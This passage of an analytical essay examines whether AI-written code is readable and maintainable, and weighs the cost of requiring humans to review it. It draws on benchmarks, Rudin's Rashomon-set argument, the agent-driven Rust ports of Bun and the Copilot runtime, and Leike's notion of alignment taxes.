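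With four calls each, best-of-*n* did at least as well as quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a reviewer agent or retrieved examples in 13 or more of 16 comparisons. The comparisons used measures that had no role in choosing the program, such as cognitive complexity, AI judges and security tests. For Anthropic's Opus 5.5, best-of-*n* cut maintainability problems from 21.4 to 15.3 per thousand lines, but cognitive complexity hardly changed, going from 7.7 to 7.3 per function. The model is not told to write differently under this method, so the cleaner programs were already among its ordinary attempts.

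One of the ten methods resembles the complexity list. It sends the problems the checkers find back to the model and keeps a revision only if it still passes the public tests. This halved the problems in Opus 5.5's code again, to 7.8 per thousand lines, but cognitive complexity went back up to 7.8, and an AI judge preferred the best-of-*n* programs for all four models. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in a single attempt and with this feedback.

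| Model | HumanEval+ | New programming contests | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.4%, 90.2% | 69.8%, 72.2% | 75.2%, 66.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.1%, 86.1% | 27.7%, 28.5% | 15.5%, 14.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 89.2%, 84.1% | 23.0%, 22.3% | 10.2%, 9.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.3%, 84.9% | 21.9%, 22.7% | 18.0%, 18.6% |

Three of the four models did worse with feedback on HumanEval+, an old set of 164 short functions whose solutions they have probably seen. But on contests held after July 1, 2026, which no model could have seen, none of the ten methods changed correctness by more than the margin of error. That margin was about six points, so a ten-point loss like Gemma 4 31B's would have shown up.

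Kadam gives two possible reasons. One is that a model that has memorized a solution may do worse when pushed away from it. The other is that a score already at 96% has more room to fall than to rise.

Losses remained on DeepSWE, a set of changes to real software projects that stayed private until July 2026. Opus 5.5's solve rate there fell 9 points with the checkers' feedback and 7 to 8 points with planning, self-criticism or retrieved examples. Planning and retrieval don't remove anything from a program, so the loss may have little to do with simpler code. Perhaps any extra procedure hinders a strong agent. Still, the evidence that cleaner code is just as often correct is weaker for this kind of work than for contest problems.

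### Do stronger models write clearer code?

Kadam compared thirteen models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and found that those that solved more contest problems wrote code with fewer maintainability problems per thousand lines (a correlation of −0.96). Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also wrote less eroded code on SlopCodeBench (−0.97). If hard problems generally needed complicated code, the models that solved more of them should have written more complicated programs, which is the opposite of what Kadam found. How fast the programs ran was almost unrelated to how many contest problems a model solved (0.22).

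The models solved between 22% and 70% of the contest problems, so these correlations mostly reflect the difference between weak and strong models. They don't show that the next strong model will write clearer code than the last. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, erosion rose between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and again after GPT-5.5. Kadam also scored every program, including incorrect ones, so some of the pattern may come from failed programs being messier.

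Smaller models show no such pattern. *PreMaQ* (Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models with 6.7 to 27 billion parameters on 2,695 Python tasks. The share of tests passed rose with model size from 52.5% to 82.0%, but the Maintainability Index of correct programs fell from 78.2 to 66.2. Some of the fall occurred because the larger models solved harder tasks. But the index also fell on HumanEval+, from 74.9 to 69.3, although the smallest model passed 83% of the tests there. A second score for the same programs, based on an automatic checker's warnings, improved from 4.0 to 6.0 out of 10.

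The two scores disagree partly because the index depends so much on length. Its formula is

100 × (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*) ÷ 171

where *L* is the number of lines, *C* is cyclomatic complexity and *V* grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code. Doubling the number of lines costs 6.6 points by itself, while ten extra decisions cost only 1.3. The larger models may just have written longer programs.

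Wakamatsu and colleagues also looked at tasks that two or more of the models solved. The best-scoring and worst-scoring correct programs for the same task differed by an average of 8.5 points on the index and 2.8 on the checker's score. As far as these scores measure complexity, the extra complexity in the worse program was accidental, because another model solved the same task without it.

Strong models can also write code that is short but has too little structure. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The high-scoring solutions had a median of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 in the originals, although some of the missing code may be for features the tests never use. Solutions from the four models examined more closely had only 10% to 29% as many functions as the originals, and the functions were longer (62% longer for Gemini 3.1 Pro). GPT-6 Astra's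 code on SlopCodeBench is structured similarly.

### Scores that reviewers never confirmed

These experiments measured the code, and some collected people's opinions of it, but none counted the errors that reviewers found. Robeyns and Aitchison's annotators preferred the quality-trained Qwen's program in 78.6% of 159 pairs, but they chose the snippet that looked better, which could have better names and a hidden bug. Kadam's raters, who scored programs on a five-point scale, largely agreed with the automatic checkers, but they too were judging how the code seemed, in this case how maintainable.

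Kadam cites an analysis of about 24,000 ratings of 427 pieces of code. Cognitive complexity was related to how long people took to understand the code and how understandable they found it. Results were mixed on whether it was related to how correctly they understood the code, which matters most in a review.

A limit on cyclomatic complexity can also point reviewers to the wrong function. It would have flagged the bloated leap-year function but not the fast one, which has the mistake.

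Splitting code into smaller functions can even hide a mistake. Suppose one helper function returns a discount as a percentage, and another takes it as a fraction. Each is a single line with a complexity of 1, and each matches its own description. In one long function, the two lines might have been next to each other, and a reviewer would have been more likely to notice the mismatch.

The closest evidence about reviewers comes from the experiment with 385 developers, who accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that removing branches would help reviewers, but not that moving the same branches into smaller functions would. Researchers could test whether the complexity list helps reviewers by planting the same bug in programs written with and without the list, then giving reviewers the same amount of time to find it.

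## How far a readability requirement can limit what AI systems do

Suppose a company refuses to run any AI-written program that its reviewers can't check by reading. What it gives up depends on which correct programs are left. Let *S* be all the correct programs for a job and *R* the readable ones among them. If the company cares about running time, then

loss = time of the fastest program in *R* − time of the fastest program in *S*

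| Job | All correct programs | Readable ones | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 12 and 15 ms | 10 and 15 ms | None |
| B | 10, 13, 14 and 20 ms | 14 and 20 ms | 4 ms |
| C | 10 and 12 ms | None | The whole job |

Rejecting the bloated leap-year function is like job A, because the plain version gives the same answers. Rejecting the fast one is like job B. Clear examples of job C are hard to find. Rejecting AlphaEvolve's way of multiplying matrices is another case of job B, because a company could use the slower school method instead. Blum's theorem produces something like job C, but only for programs that run for impossibly long times. But job B becomes job C if the customer needs an answer within 12 ms, because no readable program is that fast.

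The formula assumes that the company already knows which programs are correct. In practice, the company has to find out, which is why it wants to read them. Suppose an opaque program is worth 100 if it works and has a 5% chance of a serious bug. A readable one is worth only 90, but review has lowered the chance of a bug to 1%. If a bug costs 400, the opaque program is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400 = 75 on average, and the readable one is worth 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 400 = 85.1. If a bug costs only 50, the opaque program is better, by 92.5 to 88.6. With these numbers, the readable program is better once a bug costs more than about 148.

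### Why the loss might usually be small

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against a similar trade-off in machine learning, the common belief that a model must be less accurate if people are to understand it. One of her examples was predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. Some US courts used COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula that could draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin's alternative was a short rule that predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. She also argued that people who understand a model can spot mistakes in its data, so the understandable model may end up more accurate.

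Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, offered an explanation for why simple models do so well. They define the *Rashomon set*, named after a film whose characters describe the same crimes in different ways, as all the models that fit the training data almost as well as the best one. If *L*(*f*) is the error of model *f*, and *θ* is how much extra error people will accept, then *f* is in the set when

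*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best model) + *θ*

The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of all possible models that are in the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues argue that a large set is likely to contain a simple model. Suppose every complicated model makes nearly the same predictions as some simple one. Then a set that contains a complicated model and every model with nearly the same predictions must also contain a simple one.

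A cruder calculation shows how much the ratio matters. Suppose 500 simple models are scattered at random among all the others. If 1% of all models are good, the chance that at least one simple model is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. If only one model in a million is good, the chance is about 1 in 2,000.

The evidence comes mostly from tables of data, with a row for each person or event and a column for each fact. Semenova and colleagues tried decision trees and polynomials of increasing complexity on 52 such data sets. In all 52, the error fell and then levelled off as the models grew more complex, while the Rashomon ratio shrank. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, suggests a quick way to test for a large Rashomon set, which is to train several very different kinds of model and see whether they do about equally well.

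This may not carry over to programs, for several reasons. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces large Rashomon ratios partly to noise in the data. Whether someone is arrested again depends partly on luck, so no model can do much better than a rough rule. Sorting a list involves no luck, so a complicated method can be exactly right.

Correct programs are also rare among all possible texts, and a slight change usually breaks them. For example, adding 1 to the multiplier in the fast leap-year function makes it report 1900 as a leap year. A good program therefore lacks the many good near-variants that the argument for simple models requires.

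But programmers use what they know about the problem to look for simple programs, rather than picking them at random. The quick test is also encouraging for ordinary code, since different models often solve the same task with programs of very different complexity. For code that has to be fast, the number of acceptable programs depends heavily on *θ*. A company that accepts a program five times slower than the fastest one has many to choose from, including Kruskal's short method for minimum spanning trees on most networks. There may be only one choice if the company needs the fastest program.

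### Clear code that nobody has time to read

Even if every job were like job A, somebody would still have to read the code. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, had AI agents translate it from the language Zig into Rust. According to Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. (Anthropic owns Bun.)

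Reading that many lines at 400 an hour would take one person about 1,340 hours, or 33 working weeks, however clear the code is. SmartBear, which sells code review software, recommended staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour after a study at Cisco, so 400 is reasonable but possibly too fast. In 2009 Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk studied programmers reviewing their own small programs. The programmers found more than half of the defects when they read 200 lines an hour or less. At that speed, Bun's old code would take 67 weeks. The new code is longer. Sumner's change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take 63 weeks to read at 400 an hour.

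Sumner read "a lot of the code" himself, but not all of it. Even if he had read day and night for all 11 days at 400 lines an hour, he would have covered about 106,000 lines, a tenth of what he merged. Two other copies of Claude, told to assume the code was wrong and find out why, reviewed every line. Sumner checked that they were catching real differences from the Zig version. Much of his confidence came from Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in.

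Sumner had the agents port the code mechanically so that anyone who understood the old version would understand the new one. This approach left about 4% of the Rust code in "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler can't rule out memory errors. He expects that share to fall as the team rewrites the code in a style that suits Rust better.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port but not after it, and says the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. In Zig the line always ran, but Rust drops that kind of check from the version that users get, so the file was never added. The port was easy to read because it resembled the original code, but that resemblance also hid this mistake.

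Another regression came from a limit that an agent had set to 64, with a comment explaining that the number was a placeholder. The limit cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A person who reached that comment would probably have asked about it, so the problem here was the volume of code rather than its complexity.

The port also brought benefits. Sumner says the new version fixes 128 bugs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has used it since June. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, is more sceptical. By 27 July, the project had still not made a numbered release of the Rust version, and the number of open changes proposed by its bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. The team may never merge many of those changes, but it still has to sort through them.

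GitHub moved more slowly when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. The new version has more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reports that Stephen Toub led most of the work, converted one component at a time and spent roughly three weeks of his own time on it. At 400 lines an hour, one person working full time would need 50 weeks to read all of it and could read about 6% in three weeks.

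Toub's colleagues also reviewed the work, but Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all of it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 proposed changes. They average about 6,250 lines each, or two working days of reading. The new version was 3 to 6 times as fast in GitHub's main benchmarks, so waiting for a full review would have delayed that speedup.

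Even if people had to read every line, using AI would still take much less labour than writing the code by hand. Sumner estimates that porting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, or about 150 working weeks in total. One person could read the million new lines in less than half that time. But the rule would cap output at what people can read, which is about 64,000 lines a month for a full-time reviewer. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a Microsoft job advertisement with a target of a million lines per engineer per month, 16 times as many. The paper warns that it is naive to expect a few engineers to modernise huge systems in months.

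### Why competition makes small costs matter

An *alignment tax* is any extra loss, expense or delay that comes from making an AI system do what people want. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided these taxes into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A *performance tax* makes the system worse at something. Examples are the speed lost in job B and the accuracy that models lost when researchers trained them to be checkable. A *development tax* is the money and effort that alignment takes, such as reviewers' pay. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before anyone can use the result.

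For the Bun port, the delay would have been the largest of these. At $100 an hour, reading the original number of lines would cost about $134,000, less than Sumner's bill for the AI. But it would take one reader 33 weeks, compared with 11 days for the port. Ten readers could finish in a little over three weeks, still twice as long as the agents took to write the code.

Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by how much extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If it always needs two attempts instead of one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, but one of the four attempts would have happened anyway.) Having a model write a program twenty times and keeping the clearest version would be a tax of 1,900%. That may be fine for a single function that costs a few cents, but twenty ports of Bun would have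 cost $3.3 million.

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Customers can easily switch to another company's model, so a company that charges 10% more for the same work could lose many of them in the long run. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more safety restrictions than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The rivals were more widely used, although Leike notes that they differed in other ways too. A company that waits for people to read its code faces the same pressure from competitors that don't. A standard that every company had to follow would remove much of this pressure.

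The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to the original model. Readable code might likewise save money overall if it makes later changes cheaper. In SlopCodeBench, longer programs cost more to extend with agents. But review slows a company down immediately, while the savings might take a year to appear, and the company may lose customers to a competitor before then.

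Competition matters less for work that a company doesn't sell. Leike gives the example of using AI to do alignment research. If that research costs 1% as much as developing a new model, a tax of 1,000% raises the cost to only 11%, and he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable. The same reasoning might apply to the code that monitors a company's AI agents, because that code is a small part of what the company writes and customers don't compare its speed with a rival's.

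### Where to require readable code

Some developers require readable code everywhere. In *When I reject AI code even if it works*, Brasil (2026) says he rejects AI code if he can't explain the approach in his own words, or if the change is bigger than the problem requires. More often than not, he throws out everything from his first session with an agent and starts again, and big tasks still take him days. Microsoft's .NET team applied its usual standards to AI-written changes to the .NET runtime, the core of a widely used programming platform. It merged 535 changes from an AI agent in ten months, adding more than 95,000 lines.

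*Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an OpenAI team that chose speed. Its three engineers, later seven, built a product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any of it by hand. The table shows how many full-time readers each project would have needed to keep up with its agents if each reader covered 400 lines an hour.

| Project | New lines | Time taken | Readers needed |
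|---|---|---|---|
| .NET runtime | 95,000 | 10 months | 0.1 |
| OpenAI's product | 1,000,000 | 5 months | 2.9 |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | 3.4 |
| Bun | 1,009,272 | 11 days | 40 |

The .NET team could read everything in under six hours a week. OpenAI's seven engineers could also have done it, but it would have taken about 40% of their time. Only Bun had far too little time to read everything, and a delay of several months would have given it enough.

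Reading all the code teaches programmers how a system fits together, which no test does. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, recalls that they used to learn this by reading one another's changes. They need that knowledge when something breaks in a way nobody foresaw. The drawbacks of reading everything are the lost time and the loss in jobs like B and C. A strict rule may also fail without anyone noticing, because a reviewer with too much to read can approve a change after a glance. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, has dropped his earlier advice to review every line. He now says that every change needs some review and a person responsible for shipping it, but that an AI can do much of the reviewing.

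#### Only in the critical parts

A company can save its reviewers' time for the code where a mistake would do the most harm. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (2026) describes how nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 changes on 21 October. If they had divided the changes among themselves and read for eight hours, they would have had less than four minutes for each. Automatic checks and AI reviewers examined every change, and the engineers concentrated on the riskier ones and on cases where the AI reviewers disagreed. If one change in twenty were risky, each engineer would have about seven to read that day, with more than an hour for each.

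This policy fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a readable program was worth choosing only if a bug would do serious harm. It also lets a company use fast, opaque code where a mistake would do little harm. Sometimes the programming language marks the dangerous code. Bun's unsafe blocks contain about 27,000 lines, which one person could read in under two weeks, although judging them often requires reading the surrounding code too.

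Reviewing only the critical parts works only if somebody knows in advance which parts are critical. The regressions Sumner describes were mostly wrong behavior rather than corrupted memory, so reading only the unsafe blocks would probably have missed them. A function that checks for leap years looks harmless, but a billing system may use it to calculate what every customer owes. If an AI sorts the changes by risk, people must also be able to trust the sorting, because a dangerous change labeled "low risk" would get no human review.

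#### Only the specifications and interfaces

Other teams read a description of what the program should do and how its parts connect, but not the code inside each part. OpenAI's engineers specified what they wanted and built ways for the agents to check their own work. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, made "I will not read a line of this code" a rule for his own projects and relies on tests, guardrails and monitoring instead. He admits that it isn't yet safe to stop reading code.

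Under this policy, reading time no longer limits how much code a company can produce, and nothing is lost in job B or even job C. How well the policy works depends on what replaces reading. A proof is the strongest replacement when people can write a complete specification. In a rewrite, the old program can serve as the specification.

Checking AI-written code can take longer than writing it. When Anthropic moved the service through which customers reach its models from Python to Rust, Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that it was harder to establish that the new service matched the old one, because customers rely on quirks that no test covers and nobody had a complete definition of correct behavior. The engineers used the old service to verify the new one, and teams of agents found and fixed the differences.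 A reader would have struggled to find those quirks in the new code, however clear it was, because the code doesn't show which quirks customers depend on.

New products have no old version to compare with, and their owners may have to repair them. OpenAI's team organised its code primarily so that its coding agent could understand it. In a forum discussion of *Harness engineering*, an engineer objected that he would have to read and fix such code when it broke. This objection matters less as agents get better at repairs, but it matters most when the agents have failed. A company that has just rewritten a service can switch back to the old one while it looks for the fault, but a company whose agents built everything from scratch must first learn how its product works.
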